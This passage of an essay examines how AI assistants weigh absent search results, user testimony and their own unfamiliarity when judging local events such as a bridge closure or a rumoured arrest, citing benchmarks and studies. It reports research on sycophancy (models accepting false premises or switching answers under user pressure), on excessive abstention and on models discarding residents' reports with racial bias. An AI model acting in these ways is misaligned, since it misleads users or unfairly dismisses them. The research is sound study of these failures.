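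In half the pairs, the inadequate source is partial, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete but covers the wrong thing, as a full list of the conference's main-track papers does when the question is about all tracks. A complete register of motorway closures would be the equivalent for the bridge.

Min and colleagues tested three smaller models: Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. Their first prompt asked for a label without explaining the rule. They then tried several others, including one that stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the table below, an unjustified "no" is one given when the evidence was inadequate, and a needless "unknown" is one given when the evidence was complete.

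| Model | Unjustified "no", without the rule | Needless "unknown", without the rule | Unjustified "no", with rule and reasoning | Needless "unknown", with rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 27.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 24.8% | 4.9% |

Without the rule, all three models tended to answer "no" without justification, an error that would lead an assistant to deny a real bridge closure. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it offered the labels "certified negative" and "unknown" without explaining them. But the models still made many such errors after Min and colleagues explained the rule.

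The models did worst on examples where only the type of source implied that the list was partial, answering between 0% and 28% of these correctly under the four main prompts. They got 82% to 100% right when the type of source implied a complete list, so they were mostly answering "no" in both cases. Qwen reached 58% on the partial lists when Min and colleagues asked it to review its first answer, but its score on the matching complete lists fell to 54%.

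The four kinds of partial source in these examples were an activity feed, an update bulletin, a highlights digest and a briefing summary. Much of what a small council puts online is also partial. A model that treats the council's news feed as a full record of the town's events will deny many events that happened.

Min and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Asking Qwen to review its answer cut its unjustified "no" answers from 26.9% to 8.8% but raised its needless "unknown" answers from 13.2% to 42.3%. The table suggests a somewhat more favorable conclusion, because stating the rule and asking for reasoning reduced both kinds of error for Qwen and Haiku. But this helped little on the hardest examples, lists that were only implicitly partial. On those, Haiku improved from 13% to 22% and Gemma from 0% to 7%, while Qwen fell from 25%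 to 16%.

The models did far better when the text stated whether its list was complete. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they got both examples right in 95% to 100% of those pairs. At least for sources that an assistant consults often, a developer could therefore attach a note such as "this register includes every closure since 2019" or "this page carries selected announcements", so that the model needn't infer coverage from a title.

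Another prompt had the models write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence was enough. When the final judgment was wrong, the earliest mistake was most often in the description of what the evidence covered (45% of Haiku's errors, 50% of Qwen's and 72% of Gemma's). Coverage is also an input to the formula.

Min and colleagues ran a similar test on real documents, using lists of papers from computational linguistics conferences and American drug labels. When they gave the models partial lists of papers without explaining the rule, Gemma correctly answered "unknown" 1% of the time, Haiku 20% and Qwen 74%. Qwen's higher score may reflect a general tendency to answer "unknown" more than an ability to tell when a list was incomplete. When given the rule but not asked to reason step by step, it answered "unknown" to every question about the papers, even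 when it had the complete list.

These are small models, and the strongest current models may do much better. The test is also easier than an assistant's task, because it treats coverage as either complete or inadequate. An assistant estimating the chance of a bridge closure has to distinguish coverage of 0.15 from coverage of 0.5, usually without being told what its search engine has missed.

### A real accident that a search called fake

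A system for checking short news videos shows how the mistake can arise when a model runs its own searches. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) describe their system in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*. It uses a small trained model to combine the judgments of two checkers. One checker looks for inconsistencies in the video. The other searches the web and estimates the probability that the video is fake. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

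One real video from a Chinese dataset reported that a man fell on a building site and a steel rod pierced him from the armpit to the back of the head. Before searching, the search-based checker reasoned that the news would typically report such a severe incident. It tried queries such as "Construction Site Rebar Accident News", found no matching report, and cited the lack of mainstream coverage as a reason for doubt. It labelled the video fake. The other checker, which rated the injury highly improbable, also labelled it fake, as did the system as a whole.

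Luo and colleagues say this treats absence of evidence as evidence of absence. They note that the accident may have happened in a region with little reporting in English, that local outlets may have used different words for it, and that the system's date limits may have excluded relevant pages. The checker made no further searches.

The same reasoning worked on a video claiming that an asteroid had hit the moon. The checker found no credible reports and correctly called the video fake. Astronomers and newspapers worldwide would have reported such an impact, so coverage was close to 1. The checker considered whether the event would have made the news in both cases, and it was right about the moon, but it apparently greatly overestimated the chance that the building site event would be reported.

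Two cases can't show how common this is. In the tests, the search-based checker labeled 95 of 238 real Chinese videos and 101 of 200 real English videos as fake. Luo and colleagues don't separate failed searches from other causes, so these figures are only an upper limit on how often the checker erred because a search found nothing.

The checker's verdicts still contained some information. The checker called 217 of the 304 fake Chinese videos fake, or 71%, compared with 40% of the real ones, so a "fake" verdict was about 1.8 times as likely for a fake video as for a real one. If a video was equally likely to be real or fake before the check, a "fake" verdict raises the probability that it is fake to only about 64%, which is much less certain than the word "fake" implies.

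The combined system made better use of this weak evidence. It correctly classified 72 of the 95 real Chinese videos that the search-based checker had labeled fake. Yet when Luo and colleagues removed that checker, accuracy on the Chinese videos fell from 86% to 80%, so its searches were useful once another model had learned how much weight to give them. But that model learned from videos already known to be real or fake, and few small towns have a collection of checked claims that could be used for the same training.

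### At low coverage, the starting probability decides

The formula's second input is the starting probability that the event happened, before any search. In small places, this usually matters more than coverage does. The table shows what three starting probabilities become after an empty search.

| Coverage | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18% | 46% | 77% |
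| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 0.98 | 0.5% | 2% | 7% |

With coverage of 0.15, an empty search moves each estimate by no more than four percentage points. At a threshold of 0.75, an assistant that starts at 20% should deny the bridge closure and one that starts at 80% should confirm it, even after the same empty search. A defender of the second view can accept this, since a well-founded starting probability is a good reason to believe something. But a user who gets a "no" after a search will probably assume that the search produced it, when the assistant was already 80% sure of that answer before searching and 82% sure afterwards.

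This is more troubling in the teacher's case. Suppose the assistant starts with a 10% chance that police arrested the teacher, and puts coverage at 0.1 because an arrest often leaves no public page. An empty search lowers the chance to 9%, so with a threshold of 0.9 the assistant should deny the arrest. A parent might then tell other parents that an AI had checked and found the story false, even though the search had lowered the chance by only one percentage point.

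Giving the parent the number instead would avoid that problem, but "There is a 9% chance that police arrested this teacher" could seriously harm an innocent person, even if the estimate is perfectly calibrated. A 46% chance that a bridge was shut doesn't harm anyone's reputation. The second view is therefore much easier to defend for roads, closures and council votes than for accusations against named people. For such accusations, the assistant could describe its search and leave out the estimate.

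The assistant still needs a reasonable starting probability for the bridge closure, since 50% was chosen only for convenience. Lorries rarely close any given bridge in any given spring, so a figure based on past closures would be far lower. But people rarely ask whether a particular bridge was closed unless something made them think it was.

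## The case for starting from what the user reports

People who say a bridge closed often believe it because they had to drive the long way round. On the third view, the assistant should treat such a report as provisional evidence that the bridge closed, help on that basis, and change its response if it finds a reason to. If the weekly paper has folded and the council's minutes are available only as a scan, a shopkeeper who watched the street stay empty for six weeks may be the best source an assistant can reach.

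### When to believe what people say

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for anything people tell one another, in or out of court. Hardly anyone thinks we could do without it. In *Testimony*, Gelfert (2018) quotes David Hume, who thought that no other kind of reasoning was commoner or more useful than reasoning from testimony, and called it "necessary to human life". Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker.

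Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that Reid's successors hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe a speaker unless there is an unanswered reason for doubt. C. A. J. Coady, who defended this position in 1992, pointed out that a person can check very few reports. Nobody has time to compare enough of them with the facts to establish that testimony is generally reliable, and relying on other people to do the checking would be circular.

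Elizabeth Fricker holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Otherwise, a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger merely because nothing about the blog looked suspicious. Her critics reply that a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in following the directions, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. One defence of Fricker's position is that the setting can supply such reasons.

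An assistant is more like the blog's reader than the traveller. It can't see the user's face and doesn't know what the neighbours think of them, so it has little of the sense for untrustworthy speakers that Reid relied on. But it can probably meet even Fricker's demand for the bridge, because people who live in the town use it, few of them gain anything by inventing a closure, and anyone who invented one would soon be found out. The reasons to believe the claim about the teacher are much weaker, because few people see an arrest and a pupil with a grudge might invent one. Reid's and Fricker's views therefore lead to much the same advice about the bridge, and their disagreement matters mostly for the teacher.

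### What a report is worth

Suppose a closure has a 5% probability (odds of 1 to 19) before anyone mentions it, and a resident is 19 times as likely to report a closure if it happened as if it didn't. The resident's report multiplies the odds by 19, which makes them even and raises the probability to 50%. The earlier bridge calculation used this 50% as its starting probability.

A multiplier of 19 corresponds to a witness who answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, since 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the user is instead passing on what a neighbour said, and each of them is right 95% of the time, the message is correct when both are right or when their two errors cancel out. The probability of that is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so the multiplier drops to 0.905/0.095, or about 9.5.

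A motive to lie lowers the multiplier by making false reports more common. If a shopkeeper with an insurance claim would report a closure one time in five when there was none, the multiplier is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75.

| What the assistant hears | Multiplier | Probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A first-hand report | 19 | 50% |
| The same report, passed on once | 9.5 | 33% |
| The same report, passed on twice | 6.4 | 25% |
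| A first-hand report from someone with a motive to lie | 4.75 | 20% |
| Two independent first-hand reports | 361 | 95% |

The last row requires reports that are actually independent. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gives a method for counting reports that share an origin, in which each origin counts once, however many people repeat it. When a user writes that "everyone in town is saying it", they may be describing forty people who read one Facebook post.

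These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If only one bridge in a thousand closes in a given spring, the same first-hand report raises the probability to just 2%. But 19 is probably far too low for an unprompted report of a particular closure. A resident who is wrong about one thing in twenty could make many different false claims, and very few of them would be that the only bridge into town was shut for weeks. The right figure depends on how often people make the particular claim falsely. False rumours that a teacher has been arrested are presumably much more common than false rumours about a bridge.

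### Three requests

How thoroughly the assistant must establish the truth of a claim also depends on what the user wants. A user might write "The bridge closed, help me write to the council", "Did the bridge close?", or "I heard the teacher was arrested, is it true?"

An assistant that is only 50% confident the bridge closed shouldn't confirm the closure if its threshold is 75%. It can still draft the letter to the council, because the user hasn't asked it to confirm anything. The letter is the user's own account, and its readers know whether the bridge closed, so an opening paragraph about being unable to verify the closure would only get in the way. The assistant should ask for the dates and losses instead of filling them in, because one invented date could discredit a true complaint. If it finds a notice dating the closure to April when the user has written May, it should mention this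 before the user sends the letter.

A haulier who asks "Did the bridge close?" is reporting almost nothing. They may have read something on a drivers' forum, or may just be checking a route. If people are three times as likely to ask this when there has been a closure, the question raises the probability of a closure from 5% to only 14%. The assistant therefore has little to start from under the third view, and has to search and estimate as the second view recommends. It can also ask whether the haulier saw the bridge shut or heard about it from someone else, because a driver's report of seeing a barrier is much better evidence than a forum post.

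The question about the teacher combines hearsay, a request for a verdict, and possible harm to someone outside the conversation. On the same illustrative numbers, a rumour passed on once makes the arrest 33% likely. Even two independent eyewitnesses would make it only 95% likely, below the 99% that the earlier example required for confirming an arrest. The assistant should decline to confirm the arrest and avoid replies that treat it as settled, such as speculation about the charge.

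### Do models weigh reports sensibly?

Language models give information somewhat less weight when it is presented as hearsay. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave 15 configurations of language models a short scene, a statement about it, and one new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. When the new sentence followed "Here is something else you learned", the models' probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Replacing that phrase with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. In several of them, it also made the probability move the wrong way more often. Jhang's material specifies only which way each sentence should move the estimate, so the experiment can't show whether the discount was the right size.

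Models give other cues more weight than they deserve. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 openly available models, adding a right or wrong suggestion in 21 phrasings. The answers depended heavily on how sure the user sounded and on whether the suggestion came from a friend, an expert, an article or another AI. The phrasing with the largest effect was "we think", which made the opinion sound shared between user and model. When the suggestion was wrong, this phrasing cut accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Whether users claimed or disclaimed expertise in the subject changed accuracy by at most two points.

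Seo and colleagues did not test eyewitness reports, but if the pattern also applies to them, a hesitant resident who saw the barrier could have less influence than a confident stranger who didn't.

A model can also disregard a witness entirely. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, connect her idea to an experiment in which a participant draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports its colour, and the model must state how reliable it thinks the participant is. An answer of 50% gives the report a multiplier of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

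The researchers varied only the description of the participant. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model discarded 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% from those described as white. Models often justified discarding a report as impartiality and wrote that they were leaving race out of the assessment. When they did assess the participant, they trusted those described as Black slightly more, so an audit of only those cases would have missed the gap in discarded reports. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the rate at which they discarded them. A developer who adds a similar warning about local events could therefore end up with an assistant that ignores residents' reports instead of weighing them carefully.

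A rule that disregards every user's report applies to everyone alike, so it isn't testimonial injustice in Miranda Fricker's sense. But like the source requirement, it disadvantages people in small places most.

### Sycophancy about facts

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with a user. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two forms. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a verifiably false claim, then accepts it when the user pushes back. An example would be agreeing under pressure that the bridge closed when the crossing logs show that it didn't. In opinion sycophancy, the model moves from a neutral position to endorsing the user's view, which here might be that the council handled the closure disgracefully.

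Agreement about an event with little record is harder to classify. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the claim is false, and it studies only questions the model demonstrably knows the answer to, so as not to confuse sycophancy with ignorance. An assistant with no information about the bridge doesn't know the answer, so it isn't giving up anything it knew if it believes the shopkeeper.

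*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ignorance contributes to models changing their answers when a user suggests a different one. Seven models answered the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times each, to see whether their answers varied, and were then given a wrong suggestion. Models switched 10% to 29% of the time on average, depending on the subject, on questions they had always answered the same way, and 30% to 40% of the time on questions where their answers had varied. Models are thus likely to be especially easy to persuade about small places, which is reasonable when the user witnessed the event but dangerous when they are repeating a rumour.

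In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) define factual sycophancy as giving a user's claim more weight than its evidence justifies, a definition that fits the bridge better. They found that models also adopt claims from other sources, and follow an apparently credible source more readily than the user. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which suggests that pleasing the user isn't the main cause.

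Sycophancy is hard to reduce without also making a model less responsive to trustworthy sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a source described as trustworthy suggested an answer, Opus 5 switched to it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both kinds of change. In two small open models, setting a thousand of the model's billions of weights to zero also lowered both, even though those weights were chosen only for their part in sycophancy.

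Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. Disabling a few components that carry the user's opinion greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. But accuracy on questions a model can already answer doesn't show whether it will accept new information from someone better informed, which is what matters for the bridge. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a user's word should get. A developer who tests only whether an assistant resists false claims could make it reject true ones as well.

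### When the user has it wrong

The best evidence against starting from the user's account comes from the Stanford audit of AI assistants and BBC news, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). In one part of the audit, the researchers asked each of four assistants 100 questions about real events in the United States and Canada. Each question contained a *false premise*, an untrue assumption. The test ran over four days in February 2026, with web search switched on.

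One question was what share of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article put the figure at 53% but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. An assistant could choose 53%, one of four other percentages, or "insufficient information to answer".

On ordinary questions, the four assistants had scored between 88% and 96%. With false premises, they scored between 19% and 70%.

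| Assistant | Noticed the false premise | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 accepted the false premise in the other 64% of cases. Suzgun and colleagues describe this as deferring to the user's facts rather than the user's opinions, meaning that the assistant takes the framing as true and then looks for material that fits it.

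Grok noticed fewer errors than Claude but chose more correct options. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to Grok's search, which often led it to the right answer without commenting on the false detail. Claude often spotted the false detail but then failed to find the true one or chose a wrong option anyway. The format may have widened the gap, because the paper also equates a correct answer with abstaining. An assistant that chose 53% and explained that the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform would lose the point, even though its user learned the truth. Another could earn the point by choosing "insufficient information" simply because it found no Heritage figure.

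Like NewsGuard's audit of false claims, the experiment can't measure the harm of doubting people who are right, and most residents who mention a closure are probably right. If one premise in twenty is false, an assistant that accepts 64% of false premises would wrongly accept the premise in about 3% of conversations, while one that rejects every premise would wrongly doubt the user in 95%. Suzgun and colleagues call their results suggestive probes, not a measure of everyday behaviour, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

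In another respect, the test was too easy, because the BBC had covered every event and an assistant could find a page that contradicted the user. If a user misremembers the month of the bridge closure, or even which town it was in, the assistant may never find such a page. Better search can't protect against that kind of error, so the third view needs some other safeguard.

### Saying whose account it is

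As a safeguard, the assistant can state what it is relying on. It might write, "I've based this letter to the council on your account. I haven't found a record of the closure, so it would help to attach any photographs or receipts you have." The user gets the letter and learns that the assistant has added no evidence. Under the rule of counting each origin once, a neighbour who reads the reply shouldn't treat it as a second source, because it only restates the user's report.

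The user may leave out the qualification and paste only the confident paragraphs into a Facebook post, where they will look like an AI's findings. This does little damage if the claim is about a bridge, but it could do a great deal if the claim is an accusation. The assistant therefore shouldn't write, even provisionally, a post warning other parents that police have arrested the teacher.

Withholding acceptance in this way has its own risk, because the user may be a pupil whom the teacher has hurt, or that pupil's parent. Treating them as a probable liar would be the wrong that Miranda Fricker describes. But the assistant can take the user seriously without judging the teacher. It can explain how to report the matter to the police or a child protection service, help the user write down what they saw while they remember it, and discuss how to keep the child safe in the meantime. This help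 is useful if the account is true, and it brings the accusation to people who can investigate it instead of to the whole town.

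## Can models tell when a place or event is unfamiliar?

An assistant that takes a resident's word for the bridge closure has to recognize that the resident has better information about it. The other two views depend on the same ability. If a model mistakes a plausible guess about the town for something it learned, it has no reason to look for a source, and it will also misjudge how likely the closure was before any search.

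### How much models recall about rare subjects

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in two large sets of trivia questions. They treated a document as relevant if it named both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, correctly answered about 25% of questions with ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with ten thousand.

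The researchers also tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had few, because the first version had already done badly on them. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is further evidence against the idea that these questions are harder.

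A bridge closure recorded in one notice on a county website would be at the bottom of this scale. Larger models did better, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need around a quadrillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to do well on rare facts, compared with BLOOM's 176 billion.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found much the same with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions ranked by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The strongest model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, got 16% of those right, so size helped mainly with popular subjects.

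Some of the right answers were probably guesses. Models did well when asked which country something was in, whether or not it was popular, and Mallen and colleagues suggest that the models could guess the country from the name. A model could likewise infer a town's region from its name, and perhaps which river runs through it, so getting those details right wouldn't show that the model had read anything about the bridge.

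Newer models recall far more, as Gemini 3 Pro's score of 71% on SimpleQA suggests. But SimpleQA doesn't sort its questions by how well known their subjects are, so the score doesn't show how far recall of the rarest facts has caught up. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked recent small models to identify Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and sorted these subjects by Wikipedia views. Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-viewed tenth and 68% for the most-viewed tenth. Qwen3-14B, a general multilingual model, reached only 16% for the most-viewed tenth. So the gap between famous and obscure subjects persists, at least in small models.

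### Questions about American counties

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tests models' local knowledge with 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. About four in ten, such as one about a county's median household income, come from the census and similar official sources. The rest come from local discussions on Reddit and from local newspaper stories published in 2020 and 2021. The researchers tested eleven models from memory and two of them again with web search, which the paper counts as thirteen models.

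The best scores were 56.8% on questions with non-numerical answers and 15.5% on numerical questions, where an answer had to be within 2% of the true figure. Both came from models that could search.

Without search, all eleven models gave a substantive answer to at least 99% of the non-numerical questions, though the prompts allowed them to express uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every one and got about 40% right.

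Numerical questions were the one clear exception. GPT-4o answered only 39.8% of them, while its successor, GPT-4.1, answered them all. Each got 6.2% right. If that 6.2% is a share of all the questions, GPT-4o gave a wrong figure 34% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 94% of the time. Someone relying on these figures would be much better off with GPT-4o, which gave just as many right answers and far fewer wrong ones, though Gao and colleagues treat its low answer rate as a worrying avoidance of numerical reasoning.

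Search improved one model's results and worsened the other's. The table divides the non-numerical results into right, wrong and missing answers. Accuracy is again the share of all questions answered correctly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search | 56.8% | 34.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1, from memory | 47.0% | 53.0% | 0% |
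| GPT-4.1, with search | 35.6% | 57.3% | 7.1% |

Gao and colleagues report that search improved Gemini by 13.6 points, but their own results give a gain of 4.3. The larger figure is the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, without it. They seem to have made the same comparison for the numerical questions, where they report a gain of 5.3 points for Gemini although Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% both with and without search.

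Search helped Gemini more than the corrected gain suggests, because its wrong answers fell by nearly 13 points. Some became correct, and in other cases Gemini said it didn't know. GPT-4.1 also declined to answer more often with search, but its wrong answers increased. A model can therefore abstain more often and still become less reliable if it abstains on the wrong questions. Search did help GPT-4.1 on numerical questions, raising its score from 6.2% to 15.5%, perhaps because a census figure is easier to find than the subject of an old Reddit thread.

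These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would presumably score higher. LocalBench is easier than the bridge question in one way, because somebody had already written down every answer in a census table, a newspaper or a public forum. The benchmark therefore measures how often models answer wrongly about real places, but it can't measure how they respond to an event that never happened.

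### Questions about invented events

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested models on things that, as far as the researchers could tell, don't exist. To invent names for events, places and creative works, they took phrases that recur among real names in a category, such as "Battle for" among historical events, and joined them to more distinctive words from other names in the same category. This produced names such as "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "Delta Air train crash". They then searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents and threw out every name that appeared in it. The benchmark has 25,510 invented names and 36,901 invented technical terms.

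The researchers asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, when it happened and where. Only the first question leaves open whether the thing existed. A language model then judged whether each reply gave information as if the thing were real. The table gives the share of replies that did so for a sample of invented names.

| Model | Does it exist? | What was it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
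|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |

The direct question fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest models tested, 9% of the time, and the other questions fooled it 14% to 31% of the time. GPT-OSS did better than Gemini on the direct question but far worse on the rest. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave the disaster a second name.

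People who have heard about a bridge closure are likely to ask when the bridge will reopen, not whether it closed. An assistant might do better to ask itself whether the bridge closed before it answers. That could catch some questions about invented events, as long as the assistant doesn't deny a real closure merely because it has never read about it.

Larger or newer models weren't reliably better. Within the Qwen 3 family, replies that treated invented names as real generally became rarer up to 14 billion parameters, then much more common at 32 billion. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better than the newer 3.6 Flash on all four questions. Across seven open models, false replies were somewhat more common for the invented things that looked most plausible. A lorry hitting a bridge would be highly plausible even if nobody had made such a claim before.

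Replies in which a model abstained could also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found false or invented information in 17%. Qwen 3 8B, for example, correctly doubted the "Delta Air train crash" but then claimed that a 2017 derailment near Atlanta's airport had grounded a Delta plane. Asked about the bridge, an assistant might similarly say it knew of no closure last spring but mention one two years earlier that didn't happen either.

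Llama 3.1 8B had the best results in the table, but it also abstained relatively often on well-known things that do exist. A model can score well on invented names just by doubting everything, so Jung and Gonen compared how models treated invented, rare and common items. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item, abstention on invented items had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on rare real ones, and only 0.31 with abstention on common ones. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rates rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.)

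Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use invented items in place of rare ones, which are harder to collect. If a model reacts in much the same way to rare real events and invented ones, its failure to recognize a local event is very weak evidence that the event didn't happen. Suppose that a model fails to recognize 90% of invented closures and 85% of real ones in small towns. Failing to recognize a closure then multiplies the odds that it happened by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, which lowers a 50% probability to about 49%. The model therefore has good reason to search or abstain rather than deny the closure.

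The benchmark can't distinguish abstention from denial. Under its judging instructions, a model fails only if it gives information about the item as if it were real, so a statement that no such crash happened would apparently pass. A model that denied everything would get a perfect score, as it would in NewsGuard's audit.

The definition of "non-existent" has a similar weakness. Jung and Gonen count something as non-existent if its name has no exact match in their document collection, which ends in 2023, because real named things tend to be mentioned somewhere. This closed-world assumption fails for events that leave little record. For example, there may really have been a miners' strike at a place called Dock Hill.

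The researchers ran two further checks on a sample of 2,260 items. Gemini with Google Search judged 4.6% of them to be real, and 6.9% appeared in the collection under a slightly different name. Removing these hardly changed the results. But both checks relied on written records, so neither could detect a real event that nobody had written about.

This matters less for the table than it may seem, because a model that has read nothing about a strike and still gives its date is inventing it, whether or not the strike happened. PhantomBench is therefore a fair test of whether models make up details, though it would be a poor source of training examples for a local news assistant.

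### Signals of familiarity inside a model

When a model invents details about something unfamiliar, its internal activity often still contains signs of that unfamiliarity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signs in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

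Researchers examined a model's internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, an additional network that re-expresses this activity as a large set of components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost exclusively on known names, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. The same components made this distinction for cities as well as for players, films and songs.

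The researchers then changed these components to see whether the model's answers depended on them. Raising the "unknown" component in the smallest model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and also decline to answer about a famous basketball player. In one example, the model correctly declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented facts about him after the researchers raised the "known" component. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models. The "unknown" component seems to work partly by interfering with the steps that normally carry facts about a name into the answer.

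These findings concern names, whereas a bridge closure usually has no name, and the town's name may be familiar even when the closure isn't. The experiments didn't test unfamiliar events in familiar places, but they suggest a risk. If recognizing a name makes a model more likely to supply facts, the model could be more likely to invent details in response to a false report about a well-known town than to the same report about an obscure one.

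Brzezinka's study of Polish names suggests that the signal can also be too coarse. It covered 1,200 real people and cities and 240 invented ones. For each model, Brzezinka trained a simple classifier to tell the real names from the invented ones using only the model's internal activity at the end of the question, before it began its answer. Given one real and one invented name, the classifiers for four models scored the real one higher between 86% and 93% of the time. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names did so 79% of the time, so spelling may explain some of these results.

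Among the real names, the score rose with popularity in the models adapted to Polish but barely changed in Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which are general multilingual models. Further training on Polish text seems to explain the difference, since the scores of two models adapted this way tracked popularity better than those of the models they were built from.

A local user needs to know how much a model knows about a town, as well as whether it recognizes the town. A general model may recognize that a small Polish town is real but have little internal indication of how much less it knows about that town than about Kraków. Brzezinka makes the related point that a model can register that something exists without having any usable facts about it.

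### From doubt to abstention

A signal of unfamiliarity is useful only if it affects what the model writes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by asking GPT-4o the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice. The first time, it had to choose one of four answers, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probability it gave to the answer it chose. The second time, it could also decline to answer. It declined more often on questions where it had been less confident the first time. Its confidence predicted whether it would decline much better than the difficulty of the question did.

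GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. Under the threshold rule, that would be the right cutoff for answering if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 points. The instructions probably influenced the figure, because they included warnings that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

Kumaran and colleagues directly changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence to test whether it caused the abstention. They compared the model's internal activity on questions where it was confident with its activity on questions where it wasn't, then added or subtracted the difference while it responded to new questions. The model declined 66.5% of these questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest. This is strong evidence that something like confidence helps determine whether models of this kind answer.

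The same results show that models can make poor use of their sense of what is unfamiliar. When GPT-4o had to answer everything, it got 63.7% right. When it could decline, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the rest. Declining removed about 34 right answers per hundred questions and only 23 wrong ones. By the threshold rule, that is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 points. Declining this often could be sensible for claims about a teacher's arrest, but it would poorly serve a haulier who needs the best available guess about a road.

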